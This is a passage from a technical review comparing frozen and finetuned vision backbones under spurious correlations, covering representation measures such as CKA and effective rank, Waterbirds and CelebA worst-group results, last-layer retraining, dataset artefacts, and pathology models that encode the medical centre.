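where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The value lies between 0 and 1. It stays at 1 if one backbone's features are a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other's, so CKA avoids the weakness of the distance $d$. Kornblith and colleagues found that it could match corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starts. For finetuning, one would compare each layer with its own pretrained version and see where in the network the features changed, which would fill the gap that Angelov and colleagues acknowledge.

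CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, and a confounder may not be among them. Suppose the pretrained features have a core direction with variance 100 and an independent confounding direction with variance 1. Finetuning leaves the first unchanged and triples the size of the second, which raises its variance to 9. For independent directions the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{100\times100 + 1\times9}{\sqrt{100^2+1^2}\ \sqrt{100^2+9^2}} \approx 0.997$$

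The backbone's response to the confounder has tripled, yet CKA is still close to 1. A low CKA would be just as hard to interpret, because harmless specialisation would also lower it.

Effective rank describes a single feature space. It estimates how many directions the features really use, and Roy and Vetterli introduced it in *The Effective Rank* (2007). A common version starts from the variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_D$ along the main directions of the features and turns them into shares $p_k = \lambda_k/\sum_j\lambda_j$. Then

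$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big)$$

If the features of a ViT-Base have equal variance in all 768 directions, their effective rank is 768. If finetuning on ten classes shrinks each class to a single point, the ten points span at most nine directions, so the effective rank cannot exceed 9. Effective rank therefore quantifies the contraction, which the comparison of random and k-means prototypes shows only indirectly, and it needs no classifier.

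Effective rank does not show what the remaining directions encode. If three directions hold 80%, 10% and 10% of the variance, the effective rank is about 1.9, whether the dominant direction encodes the bird or the water behind it. The measure may also make freezing look better than it is, because a pretrained backbone with hundreds of active directions can devote several of them to backgrounds. Comparing the variances of different groups of images, such as waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water, ties the spectrum more closely to a confounder than a single value for all images can.

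### Decoding the confounder and trying to remove it

Unlike the measures above, a decoder predicts the confounder itself from the feature vector, as in Izmailov and colleagues' test of finetuned networks. The decoder should be scored on images in which the confounder is balanced across labels. Otherwise it could score well by using features of the bird to predict the background that usually goes with it.

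In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan and colleagues (2023) also used Waterbirds, testing whether they could find and delete background information in pretrained features before training a head. This was difficult even with full knowledge of the confounder, because the features entangle the background with the bird. They then trained a linear autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the feature vector and can reconstruct it, to separate the information into core, confounding and other parts. Removing the confounding part then improved worst-group accuracy significantly.

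A little geometry shows what entanglement does. Let a feature vector be $z = c\,v + s\,u$, where $c$ describes the bird, $s$ the background, and $v$ and $u$ are directions of length 1 with cosine $\rho$ between them. Deleting everything along $u$ removes the background completely and leaves

$$z' = c\,(v - \rho u), \qquad \lVert v - \rho u\rVert^2 = 1 - \rho^2$$

Deleting the background direction leaves the bird signal intact if $\rho = 0$, but if $\rho = 0.6$ it also removes 36% of the variance that the bird contributed. A new head can scale up the remaining signal, but it also scales up the noise in that direction. Deletion works less well on real features when several directions encode the background, because a decoder finds one good direction and removing it leaves the others in place.

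The deletion experiment is evidence that a pretrained backbone can encode the background in a form that a head cannot easily discard, though people who argue for freezing tend to treat the frozen backbone as neutral. Finetuning can separate the object from the background, but whether it does depends on the finetuning data, as in the experiments with inherited gender cues.

Decoding accuracy does not show whether a head uses the information, and it also saturates. In a low-noise feature space, a decoder may reach 99% accuracy on a background direction of size 0.1 and the same 99% after finetuning enlarges it to 1. The theory suggests that this enlargement is what makes a jointly trained head rely on the background. Reporting the size of the shift along this direction with the decoder's accuracy would reveal the change.

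### Removing tokens from the image

Vision transformers offer a convenient way to change the input and test whether a prediction depends on a confounder. Detection methods from 2025 work at the level of tokens, the vectors that represent individual patches. A transformer accepts sequences of any length, so one can leave out the tokens of a region and run the network on the rest. Let $f_y(x)$ be the score for class $y$ and $x_{\setminus R}$ the image without the patches in region $R$. The influence of the region is

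$$I(R) = f_y(x) - f_y(x_{\setminus R})$$

A 224×224-pixel image cut into 16×16-pixel patches gives 196 tokens, and a small coloured square overlaps only a few of them. If dropping those tokens sharply lowers the score for "crested auklet" and dropping an equal number of other background tokens does not, the prediction relies on the square. Dropping tokens avoids the problems of painting the region grey. They must be dropped before the first attention layer, because after it the class token and all the other patches may already contain information about the square.

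Dropping tokens one at a time can miss a confounder that appears in several places. If a lake fills 80 patches and any ten of them are enough to suggest "waterbird", removing a single patch changes almost nothing, and only removing the whole lake reveals the dependence. The method also works only for confounders that have a location. A colour cast or a scanner's noise pattern runs through every patch, so cutting out a region can't remove it. A sharp drop in the score doesn't prove that the region is a confounder either, since dropping the bird's beak should also lower the score. Someone has to judge whether the region belongs to the definition of the class.

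To compare finetuning with freezing, one would compute $I(R)$ for the finetuned model and for a head on the frozen backbone, using the same images and regions. The two models' scores can differ in scale, as feature distances can, so the share of correct predictions that change is safer to compare than the raw drop in score.

The table shows which measures answer the three questions about features, head and finetuning.

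| Measure | Do the features contain the confounder? | Does the head use it? | Did finetuning change either? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to another dataset | No answer | No answer | Shows less useful features, from any cause |
| Random against k-means prototypes | No answer | No answer | Shows tighter classes, from any cause |
| t-SNE plot | A visual hint | No answer | A visual hint |
| Wasserstein-2 distance, marked to clean images | Yes, if the marker is the only difference | Only for a prototype classifier | Yes, once both spaces share a scale |
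| Linear-probe loss on other tasks | No answer | No answer | Shows forgetting, from any cause |
| CKA | No answer | No answer | Shows how much the features changed overall |
| Effective rank | No answer | No answer | Shows how many directions remain in use |
| Decoding the confounder | Yes | No answer | Yes for the features, if run before and after |
| Removing tokens | Only if the prediction depends on it | Yes, for a confounder with a location | Yes, if run on both models |

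## Benchmarks where the background or another attribute predicts the label

Benchmarks with labelled groups, such as Waterbirds and CelebA, measure how often a model's predictions fail when the confounder points to the wrong class, which feature-space measurements do not show. On CelebA, the usual task is to recognise blond hair, with gender as the confounder. Blond men, the rarest group, make up 1% of the training images.

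Published worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds range from below 10% to 97%, but the models differ in much more than whether the backbone was frozen. Group labels, which record each image's class and confounder, can be used to train a model or only to select one from several trained models. The table lists the main results, all with linear heads. "Skewed" means that the head was trained on the ordinary training images, and "balanced" that it was trained on equal numbers of images per group.

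| Backbone | Pretraining | Weights | Head | Group labels used for | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA, blond hair (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | Frozen | Skewed | Selection | 69.7 | – | Mehta and colleagues |
| ViT-H/14 | SWAG, then ImageNet-1k | Frozen | Skewed | Selection | 90.1 | – | Mehta and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | Frozen | Skewed | None reported | 68.3 | – | Ghosal and colleagues |
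| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | Finetuned | Skewed | None reported | 89.3 | – | Ghosal and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | Finetuned | Skewed | Nothing | 74.9 | 46.9 | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | Frozen | Balanced | Training the head, selection | 88.7 | 73.1 | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | Finetuned | Balanced | Training the head, selection | 92.9 | 88.3 | Kirichenko and colleagues |
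| ConvNeXt Large | ImageNet-22k | Frozen | Balanced | Training the head, selection | 94.0 | – | Izmailov and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt Large | ImageNet-22k | Finetuned | Balanced | Training the head, selection | 94.3 | – | Izmailov and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt Large | ImageNet-22k, then ImageNet-1k | Finetuned | Skewed | None reported | 88.9 | – | Izmailov and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt Large | ImageNet-22k, then ImageNet-1k | Finetuned | Balanced | Training the head, selection | 97.2 | 92.2 | Izmailov and colleagues |

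ConvNeXt, like ResNet, is a convolutional network. ImageNet-1k is a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, drawn from a larger collection called either ImageNet-21k or ImageNet-22k.

### How far a linear probe can get

The 90.1% in the second row is the main argument for freezing. Mehta and colleagues got this result by training only a linear head on the skewed images for 20 epochs. It is slightly higher than the 89.2% they cite for group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that finetunes the whole network and uses group labels to reduce the loss on the worst-performing group.

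The score depends heavily on the backbone. These are worst-group accuracies for other frozen networks in the same study:

| Pretraining | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-H/14 | Best convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 65.3 | 66.7 | – | 69.7 |
| SWAG | 74.9 | 78.9 | 82.1 | 84.4 |
| SWAG, then ImageNet-1k | 77.8 | 87.1 | 90.1 | 87.4 |

A ViT-B/32 pretrained on ImageNet-1k has the lowest score, 57.8%. Its patches are twice as wide as those of the ViT-B/16, which lowers its score by about 7 points. A larger patch that contains a beak or a foot may also include a good deal of background.

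Mehta and colleagues conclude that large vision transformers do better than large convolutional networks. Their table supports this only in the last row, where ViT-H/14 leads by 2.7 points, while the convolutional networks lead in the other two rows. The amount of pretraining data matters much more than the architecture, since moving from ImageNet-1k to SWAG adds about 10 points for ViT-B/16 and 12 for ViT-L/16.

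The study also doesn't show that freezing caused the high score, because nobody finetuned the ViT-H/14 on Waterbirds for comparison. Only ResNet-50 has both a finetuned and a frozen result. Mehta and colleagues quote a score of 72.6% from earlier work for the finetuned version, slightly higher than their linear probe's score, so freezing gave that network no advantage.

The method still needed group labels for the validation images. For each backbone, Mehta and colleagues tried nine combinations of learning rate and weight penalty and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy. Someone who did not know about the confounder would have had to choose by average accuracy, and might have picked a worse head.

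*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) reports that an ordinary linear probe on a CLIP ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 7.9% on Waterbirds and 11.9% on CelebA, although its average accuracy was above 93% on both. The Waterbirds result is close to what a classifier would get using only the background.

### The same backbones, finetuned and frozen

Ghosal and colleagues made a matched comparison of finetuned and frozen backbones, which Mehta and colleagues did not. They used six backbones pretrained on ImageNet-21k: three vision transformers and three Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are large ResNets. They finetuned each backbone on Waterbirds and separately trained a linear probe on the frozen version. The last column gives the probe's worst-group accuracy on the training images.

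| Backbone | Finetuned (%) | Linear probe (%) | Advantage of finetuning (points) | Probe on training images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 89.3 | 68.3 | 21.0 | 80.3 |
| ViT-S/16 | 85.5 | 35.9 | 49.6 | 39.3 |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 71.7 | 0.1 | 71.6 | 13.2 |
| BiT-M-R50x3 | 80.5 | 68.3 | 12.2 | 100 |
| BiT-M-R101x1 | 77.5 | 64.9 | 12.6 | 98.2 |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 75.1 | 62.1 | 13.0 | 98.0 |

Finetuning outperformed freezing for every backbone, by margins far larger than the sampling error. It helped the transformers most, especially the smallest ones.

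The last column suggests that the probes failed in two different ways. On the small transformers, the head could not even classify the exceptions it was trained on. ViT-Ti produces only 192 features and ViT-S 384, which may not be enough for a linear head to separate landbirds from waterbirds. The ViT-Ti probe had an average accuracy of 82.3%, while a classifier that always predicted "landbird" would score about 77%. Weak features and the shortage of waterbirds may therefore explain its failure on waterbirds as much as the background does.

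The BiT probes correctly classified nearly all of the exceptions in the training set but misclassified about a third of the new ones. These backbones produce at least 2,048 features, enough for a head to memorise 56 unusual images from incidental details, as happened in the simulation by Holstege and colleagues.

### Why the marked birds gave the opposite result

In Angelov and colleagues' experiment with coloured squares, the frozen ViT scored 14 points higher than the finetuned one. In another study, on Waterbirds, the finetuned ViT-B/16 scored 21 points higher than the frozen one. The two studies used different pretraining data, tests and heads (prototypes in one, a linear probe in the other).

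Exceptions in the training data are another likely reason. Every training image of a marked species had its square, whereas Waterbirds has 240 training images in which the background doesn't match the bird. Once a network has fitted the rest, those images account for most of the remaining loss, and the network can reduce it only by recognising the birds or memorising the images. Finetuning can improve the bird features at that stage, while a linear probe can only reweight existing features.

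The course of training fits this account. When Ghosal and colleagues finetuned a ViT-S/16, the average training loss was close to zero after 20 epochs, but the loss on the exceptions took 40 epochs to level off. Average test accuracy stopped rising after 30 epochs, while accuracy on the exceptions rose until about epoch 50. Stopping training at the best average accuracy would have produced a model that relied on the background more than necessary.

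Finetuning also loses much of its robustness when exceptions become scarce. Ghosal and colleagues shrank the whole training set to a quarter and then to a tenth of its size, which left 13 and then 5 waterbirds on land:

| Finetuned backbone | All images (%) | A quarter (%) | A tenth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III-Base, a vision transformer | 82.5 | 71.7 | 60.6 |
| BiT-M-R50x3 | 80.5 | 62.1 | 52.2 |

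Part of this drop must come from having fewer images of every kind. In another experiment they removed only waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy fell again, and the BiT model was near chance after they removed 90% of these images. Kirichenko and colleagues finetuned a ResNet-50 on data with no exceptions, and its worst-group accuracy was 31.9% on Waterbirds and 21.7% on CelebA. Neither study trained a linear probe on the same reduced data. Freezing may therefore overtake finetuning at some low number of exceptions, as the results with the marked birds suggest, but these experiments do not show at what number this happens.

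### Vision transformers against convolutional networks

Ghosal and colleagues set out to compare architectures, and their conclusion changed between versions. In the 2022 preprint, a finetuned DeiT-B/16, which is a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-1k, reached only 44.6% on Waterbirds, against 60.3% for a BiT model with the same pretraining data. They concluded that transformers do much worse than convolutional networks when pretraining is small and better when it is large. The journal version replaced DeiT with the newer DeiT-III and added two more families:

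| Finetuned backbone | Type | ImageNet-1k (%) | ImageNet-21k (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III-Base | Transformer | 69.6 | 82.5 |
| Swin-Base | Transformer | 61.7 | 87.5 |
| BiT-R50x3 | Convolutional | 60.3 | 80.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 66.1 | 76.7 |

With ImageNet-1k pretraining, transformers have both the best and the second-worst scores. The journal version accordingly says that both families have limited robustness after small-scale pretraining. DeiT and DeiT-III are plain vision transformers of about the same size, so the 25-point gap between them presumably comes mostly from the training recipe.

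With ImageNet-21k pretraining, the transformers in this study lead, and ViT-B/16 scores highest at 89.3%. Izmailov and colleagues, however, finetuned 78 models on Waterbirds and saw no qualitative difference between transformers and convolutional networks. Their ConvNeXt Large reached 88.9%. It is bigger than ViT-B/16 and had an extra round of training on ImageNet-1k, so this isn't a matched comparison either, but the result shows that a convolutional network can reach a similar score. Larger pretraining sets helped all four model families in the table, by 11 to 26 points.

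When Ghosal and colleagues swapped the background behind the same bird, the finetuned ViT-B/16 kept its correct prediction in 93.9% of pairs and the largest BiT model in 92.9%. This one-point gap is much smaller than the 9-point gap in their worst-group accuracies, so sensitivity to the background may explain only part of the transformer's lead. Both percentages are probably too high, because the test used 11,788 birds, the total in the training, validation and test sets of Waterbirds, so about 41% of the pairs seem to show birds that the networks had trained on.

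To explain the transformers' results, Ghosal and colleagues traced which image patches received the most attention. In the finetuned ViT-B/16, these patches were on beaks, claws and plumage, even for a waterbird on land. In ViT-Ti/16, they were on the background when the bird was in an unusual setting. This matches the models' accuracies, but attention maps do not prove that the highlighted patches determined the prediction. The maps also cover only finetuned models, so they can't show whether finetuning shifted attention to the bird or the pretrained backbone already attended to it.

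### Replacing the head after finetuning

Finetuned models that fail in the worst group may still have good features. Kirichenko and colleagues test this with a version of last-layer retraining called Deep Feature Reweighting. They take every image of the smallest group in a held-out set and draw the same number from each of the other groups. They then fit a logistic regression to the finetuned backbone's features of these images, with an L1 penalty that sets many of the weights to exactly zero. They repeat this ten times to use more of the images, and average the resulting heads.

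The new head raised the worst-group accuracy of a finetuned ResNet-50 from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. The backbone did not change, so it must already have encoded the birds and the hair colour well. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell by about 4 points on both datasets because the new head no longer used a cue that is usually right.

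Combining these figures with the linear probe of Mehta and colleagues gives a rough division of the blame for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds:

| | Head from skewed images (%) | Head from balanced images (%) | Gain from balancing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | 69.7 | 88.7 | 19.0 |
| Finetuned backbone | 74.9 | 92.9 | 18.0 |
| Gain from finetuning (points) | 5.2 | 4.2 | |

The data used for the head mattered about four times as much as whether the backbone was finetuned. The two top-row figures come from different studies with different fitting procedures, so a difference of a point or two between the gains is not meaningful. But finetuning did not reduce performance on the worst group in either column.

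The features mattered more on CelebA. With a balanced head, the frozen backbone reached 73.1% and the finetuned one 88.3%. The frozen features may have been less useful there because ImageNet has no classes for hair colour.

Training the backbone with group labels adds little once the last layer is retrained. Izmailov and colleagues compared ordinary finetuning with group DRO on Waterbirds. With the original heads, finetuning scored 68.8% and group DRO scored 90.6%. After last-layer retraining, finetuning scored 91.1% and group DRO scored 90.0%, so group DRO had mainly learned a better head. The best group DRO runs did not improve with a new head, which suggests that their original heads were already close to the best ones for those features.

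Experiments without balanced data also show that the head is partly responsible for the errors. Besides whitening, Holstege and colleagues tried standardising, which gives every feature the same variance but leaves the correlations between features in place. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points, while standardising lowered it by about 10. Two heads trained on the same images and features thus differed by nearly 24 points because of a preprocessing step, which is a reason for caution when comparing linear probes from different papers.

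### What a better head does and does not prove

Most of the errors in these results are due to the head, in the sense that a different head on the same features avoids them. The results do not rule out that finetuning contributed to the errors by enlarging the direction that encodes the confounder. A head trained on balanced images is unlikely to rely much on that direction, so it would score well whether or not finetuning had enlarged it.

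Last-layer retraining can also show that the features are at fault. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from random weights. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 6.9%, and retraining the last layer on group-balanced data raised that only to 53.9%. With just 4,795 training images, the backbone had not learned to tell the birds apart, and no last layer could make up for that. On CelebA, which has far more images, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%, nearly as high as with pretraining.

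Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the benchmark, using a ResNet-50 to classify the background instead of the bird, so that the bird became the confounder. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, close to the 73.8% they obtained when classifying birds. It rose to 93.1% when they removed the birds from the test images. The network therefore uses whichever features correlate with the label, whether they come from the bird or the background, and a new head can shift the weights toward either.

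### The balanced data a new head needs

To build the balanced set, one needs the class and the confounder of every candidate image, and enough images from the rarest group. On Waterbirds, the validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, which allows 532 balanced images. It also helps if the backbone has never seen them. The next table compares heads fitted on three kinds of balanced images:

| Images for the new head | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) |
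|---|---|---|
| Validation images | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| Training images that the backbone had seen | 90.2 | 80.7 |
| Training images, after finetuning without any exceptions | 89.9 | 89.0 |

The last row looks paradoxical, because on CelebA a backbone trained without images of blond men gave better results than one trained with them. A likely explanation is that finetuning memorises the few blond men in the training set. Their features then fit their labels unusually well, and a head trained on those features learns little that applies to new blond men. If the backbone was not trained on these images, their features resemble those of any new photograph. When few examples break the correlation, it may therefore be better to use them only to train the head.

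A few hundred balanced images are enough to retrain a model's head but not much more. Accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 93.1% to 90.7% when Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last block of layers from scratch on these images, and to 35.6% when they retrained all the layers.

When group labels were available, finetuning and then training a balanced head worked better on both datasets than training a balanced head on a frozen backbone. Freezing could therefore be the better choice on these benchmarks only when the confounder is unlabelled. In that setting, finetuning also did better in the matched comparison by Ghosal and colleagues, provided the training data contained enough exceptions to the spurious correlation.

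### Larger models and class balance

Bigger backbones usually have better features. In experiments by Izmailov and colleagues on Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining rose almost linearly with average accuracy. The relation was much looser with the original heads. On CelebA, the highest worst-group accuracy before retraining was only 51%, from a ResNet-101 with an average accuracy of 95.45%, even though the much larger ConvNeXt XLarge had a higher average accuracy of 96.2%.

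LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that larger pretrained models improve worst-group accuracy after finetuning, but only when the classes are balanced with a suitable method. Class balancing needs no group labels. One can discard images from the larger class, show the smaller class more often, or give the smaller class more weight in the loss.

Whether discarding images is a suitable way to balance the classes depends on which class contains the exceptions to the correlation. On CelebA, the exceptions are blond men, and they belong to the smaller class, since only 15% of the training images show blond people. Discarding images of non-blond people until the classes are equal keeps every blond man and raises their share from about 1% to about 3%. On Waterbirds, both classes contain exceptions. Randomly cutting the larger class, landbirds, from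 3,682 images to 1,113 balances the classes and keeps all 56 images of waterbirds on land, but it leaves only about 56 of the 184 images of landbirds on water.

Reweighting the loss keeps all the training data, but its benefit can disappear during training. Izmailov and colleagues report about 44% worst-group accuracy on CelebA for ordinary finetuning. Class reweighting raised this to 77% when they stopped at the best validation score, but only to 46% when they trained to the end. A network that can fit every training image eventually has a tiny loss on all of them, so giving some a larger weight changes little. Choosing when to stop takes group labels for the validation images, so in practice reweighting needs some group labels too.

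LaBonte, Hill and colleagues also found that the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_g$, the covariance matrix of the finetuned feature vectors in group $g$, tended to be larger for the minority group than for the majority group in the same class. They call this difference spectral imbalance. The largest eigenvalue is the variance of the group's features along their most spread-out direction.

Spectral imbalance could raise the minority group's error rate even if the scores of both groups are, on average, equally far on the correct side of the decision boundary. Suppose that distance is 2 units, and the standard deviation is 1 in the majority group and 2 in the minority group. About 2% of the majority and 16% of the minority would then be misclassified. If spectral imbalance has this effect in real networks, part of the gap in error rates comes from the features rather than the head. The finding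 is a correlation, however, and showing that finetuning causes the imbalance would require the same measurement on the frozen backbone.

### CLIP and DINOv2

Newer backbones have not removed the problem. The 7.9% for CLIP shows that pretraining on captions does not protect a linear probe, although a ResNet-50 is among the weaker CLIP models. For self-supervised transformers, *$A^2$* (2026) reports these results on Waterbirds with DINOv2:

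| DINOv2 backbone | Procedure | Average (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, 21 million parameters | Random crops | 70.7 | 32.4 |
| ViT-S, 21 million parameters | Centre crop | 90.9 | 78.7 |
| ViT-G, 1.1 billion parameters | Centre crop | 98.0 | 94.9 |
| ViT-S, 21 million parameters | Deep Feature Reweighting | 92.4 | 90.4 |
| ViT-B, 86 million parameters | Deep Feature Reweighting | 95.5 | 94.0 |

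Size again makes a large difference, with 16 points between the small and giant models on the same crop. Using group labels for the head improves the small model by about 12 points over its centre-crop result. It is still below the 92.9% of a ResNet-50 finetuned in 2022, and the ViT-B is only about a point above it.

These rows compare crops, sizes and heads, but not finetuning with freezing, so the main question remains open for DINOv2. Repeating Ghosal and colleagues' experiment with DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, and CLIP and SigLIP, which both learn from captioned images, would answer it. The experiment would have to use the same skewed images for the finetuned and frozen versions of each backbone, with settings chosen without group labels. The older results are a poor guide to the outcome. Ghosal and colleagues' ViT-S gained about 50 points from finetuning because its frozen features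 were so weak, and a backbone with much better features has less to gain.

### Birds in the pretraining data

Waterbirds may overstate how well frozen backbones perform, because many of them already learned its species during pretraining on ImageNet-22k. When Izmailov and colleagues finetuned a ConvNeXt Large with this pretraining on Waterbirds, its score with a head trained on balanced data rose by only 0.3 points.

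Their comparison of pretraining methods supports the same conclusion. They finetuned four ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet-1k and fitted balanced heads. On Waterbirds, the network pretrained with class labels reached about 94%, and the three pretrained without labels reached between 85% and 89%. On CelebA, all four were within two points of one another. The pretraining images were the same, so the labels account for the advantage on Waterbirds, and dozens of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are birds.

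The frozen ViT-H/14 that Mehta and colleagues tested scored 82.1% with SWAG pretraining alone, and 90.1% when its developers had also finetuned it on ImageNet-1k before it was frozen. Part of the frozen backbone's accuracy therefore came from finetuning on labelled photographs, including photographs of birds.

Overlap with the pretraining data also helps finetuned models, since they start from the same weights. But a linear probe can use only the features learned in pretraining, whereas finetuning can add missing ones. A benchmark with familiar classes therefore hides the main weakness of freezing. Izmailov and colleagues found that on CelebA, satellite images and chest X-rays, training the backbone on the new images improved the features of every model they tried. They advise against using Waterbirds as a primary measure of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining.

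The pretraining data could also contain the test photographs themselves, which would be a more serious problem than shared species. The birds in Waterbirds come from photographs that have been public for years, and SWAG uses billions of Instagram images. Mehta and colleagues do not report searching for duplicates. Replacing the background would only partly hide a duplicate, because the bird's pose and plumage stay the same.

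### Pasted birds

Waterbirds images are collages of a bird and a background from different photographs. The bird keeps the lighting and sharpness of its original photograph, and a hard edge separates it from the background. This edge appears in all four groups, so it doesn't reveal the class. But it may help a network find the bird, which would make the benchmark easier than unedited photographs of birds in unusual places.

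The outlines could also leak information. If a cutout includes a thin rim of the original photograph, a duck pasted onto a forest background still has a little of its lake around it. A network could use that rim, rather than the bird, to classify the unusual combinations correctly. None of the studies here measures how often this happens. One could test for it by shrinking each outline by a few pixels before pasting and checking whether worst-group accuracy falls.

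The position of the birds is a further artefact. *$A^2$* attributes the strong results of the centre crop to a centre bias in the dataset. For the small DINOv2 model, the choice between random and centre crops changed worst-group accuracy by 46 points. A centre crop removes much of the background and keeps the bird, so it crudely removes the confounder. Random crops often have the opposite effect and may cut off most of the bird. Studies that crop their images differently therefore test different degrees of confounding.

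One advantage of pasted backgrounds is that researchers can recombine them at will. ImageNet-9, a set of nine broad object classes, has one version with random backgrounds and another with the objects alone on black. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a head on the original photographs, using features from a frozen ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The head correctly classified 92% of the objects on black and 86% of those on random backgrounds. Misleading backgrounds thus lowered accuracy by about 6 points, even on classes well covered by the backbone's training. Training the head on images with random backgrounds recovered much of the loss.

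CelebA's portraits are ordinary photographs, so they avoid the artificial look. But its confounder, gender, is harder to remove than a background, which can be cropped or replaced. Some of the features that indicate gender, such as the length and style of the hair, are in the same part of the image as hair colour. This may be one reason why a balanced head on frozen ResNet-50 features did so much worse on CelebA than on Waterbirds. Ghosal and colleagues report 94.1% on CelebA for a finetuned ViT-B/16, but their task is recognising grey hair, where 80% of the positive examples are men. In the blond-hair task, 94% of the positive examples are women. The grey-hair task has a weaker correlation and a much larger share of exceptions, so its higher score is not evidence that ViT-B/16 outperforms the models in the first table.

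## Frozen and finetuned models on images from new hospitals, cameras and generators

Researchers know the confounder in Waterbirds and CelebA and how often it doesn't match the label, but a hospital that adopts a model trained elsewhere usually knows neither. Scanners, dyes and cameras leave traces in every image, and these traces become a confounder when some hospitals contribute more sick patients than others. Patients, image sharpness and labelling habits also differ between hospitals, so testing a model on images from a new hospital doesn't isolate the effect of a confounder. The ten distribution shifts on which linear probes beat finetuning by seven points have the same weakness as evidence.

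An informative study would identify the confounder, break its correlation with the label in the evaluation images, and test the same backbone both frozen and finetuned. None of the medical studies below does all three.

### What a score at a new hospital measures

Suppose, in an invented example, that a model scores each patient by adding a disease signal and a scanner signal. The disease signal has a standard deviation of 1 and is on average 1 unit higher in sick patients. The training images come from two hospitals. The scanner at hospital A adds 1 unit to the score and the one at hospital B adds nothing, and 80% of the sick patients but only 20% of the healthy ones come from A. The AUC, the chance that a random sick patient outscores a random healthy one, is then

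$$0.64\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2}{\sqrt2}\right) + 0.32\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right) + 0.04\,\Phi(0) \approx 0.85$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In 64% of pairs the scanner favours the sick patient, in 32% both patients come from the same hospital, and in 4% the scanner favours the healthy one.

A third hospital has a single scanner, which adds the same amount to every patient's score, so the AUC there is $\Phi(1/\sqrt2) \approx 0.76$. A second model that ignores the scanner has an AUC of 0.76 at all three hospitals, so AUC at the new hospital can't distinguish it from the model that relies on the confounder. The first model's reliance on the scanner shows up in its drop in AUC from 0.85 to 0.76. It also shows up in the errors at a fixed threshold, because a new scanner that resembles the one at A pushes healthy patients' scores above the threshold.

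A drop can have other causes, though. If the new images are blurred, for example, freezing may help only because finetuned features have adapted to sharp images. A cleaner design keeps the hospitals fixed and varies how strongly the hospital predicts the label. Blur and patient mix then stay the same, so a drop that grows with the correlation suggests that the confounder is the cause.

### Pathology models that encode the medical centre

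Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue and scan them into very large images, which software cuts into patches. Pathology foundation models are backbones, mostly vision transformers, pretrained on these patches without labels. The medical centre is the likely confounder, since each centre has its own staining procedure and scanner.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested the frozen features of ten such models on 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five centres. For each patch they looked up the 50 nearest neighbours in feature space. Their robustness index compares how many neighbours share the patch's cancer type $y$ with how many share its centre $c$:

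$$R_{50} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{50} \mathbf{1}(y_j = y_i)}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{50} \mathbf{1}(c_j = c_i)}$$

Here $i$ runs over all patches and $j$ over the neighbours of patch $i$. An index below 1 means that the centre shapes the neighbourhoods more than the cancer does. Only one model, Virchow2, exceeded 1, with an index of 1.2. For four of the others, the table adds how well a classifier on the frozen features predicted the cancer type and the centre:

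| Model | Robustness index | Cancer type (%) | Centre (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 83.0 | 99.3 |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 82.9 | 98.7 |
| UNI | 0.88 | 71.3 | 95.6 |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 75.4 | 96.0 |

An index near 1 is not necessarily a good sign. Features with no information would also score about 1, because the cancer types in this dataset contain 500, 500, 400, 300 and 300 patches, and so do the centres. The two Phikon models have lower indices than the UNI models but predict the cancer type better.

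The centre also caused errors. De Jong and colleagues checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from when a nearest-neighbour classifier got a patch wrong. They used breast and colon cancer, which all five centres supplied, so a fifth of the misleading neighbours would be expected to come from the patch's own centre by chance. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from that centre.

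In this experiment, there was hardly any spurious correlation between centre and cancer type. Guessing each centre's most common cancer type gives 25% accuracy, the same as always guessing breast cancer. The centre harmed performance because it created large, irrelevant differences between images, which a nearest-neighbour head cannot ignore. A trained head can learn to ignore them, unless the centre helps predict the training labels.

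*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) covers the case in which they do give it a reason. It uses six pathology models and trains a head that combines the patch features of a whole slide into one prediction, while the correlation between centre and label increases. The measure of correlation is Cramér's V, which for two centres and two classes is

$$V = \frac{|n_{11}n_{22} - n_{12}n_{21}|}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{12})(n_{21}+n_{22})(n_{11}+n_{21})(n_{12}+n_{22})}}$$

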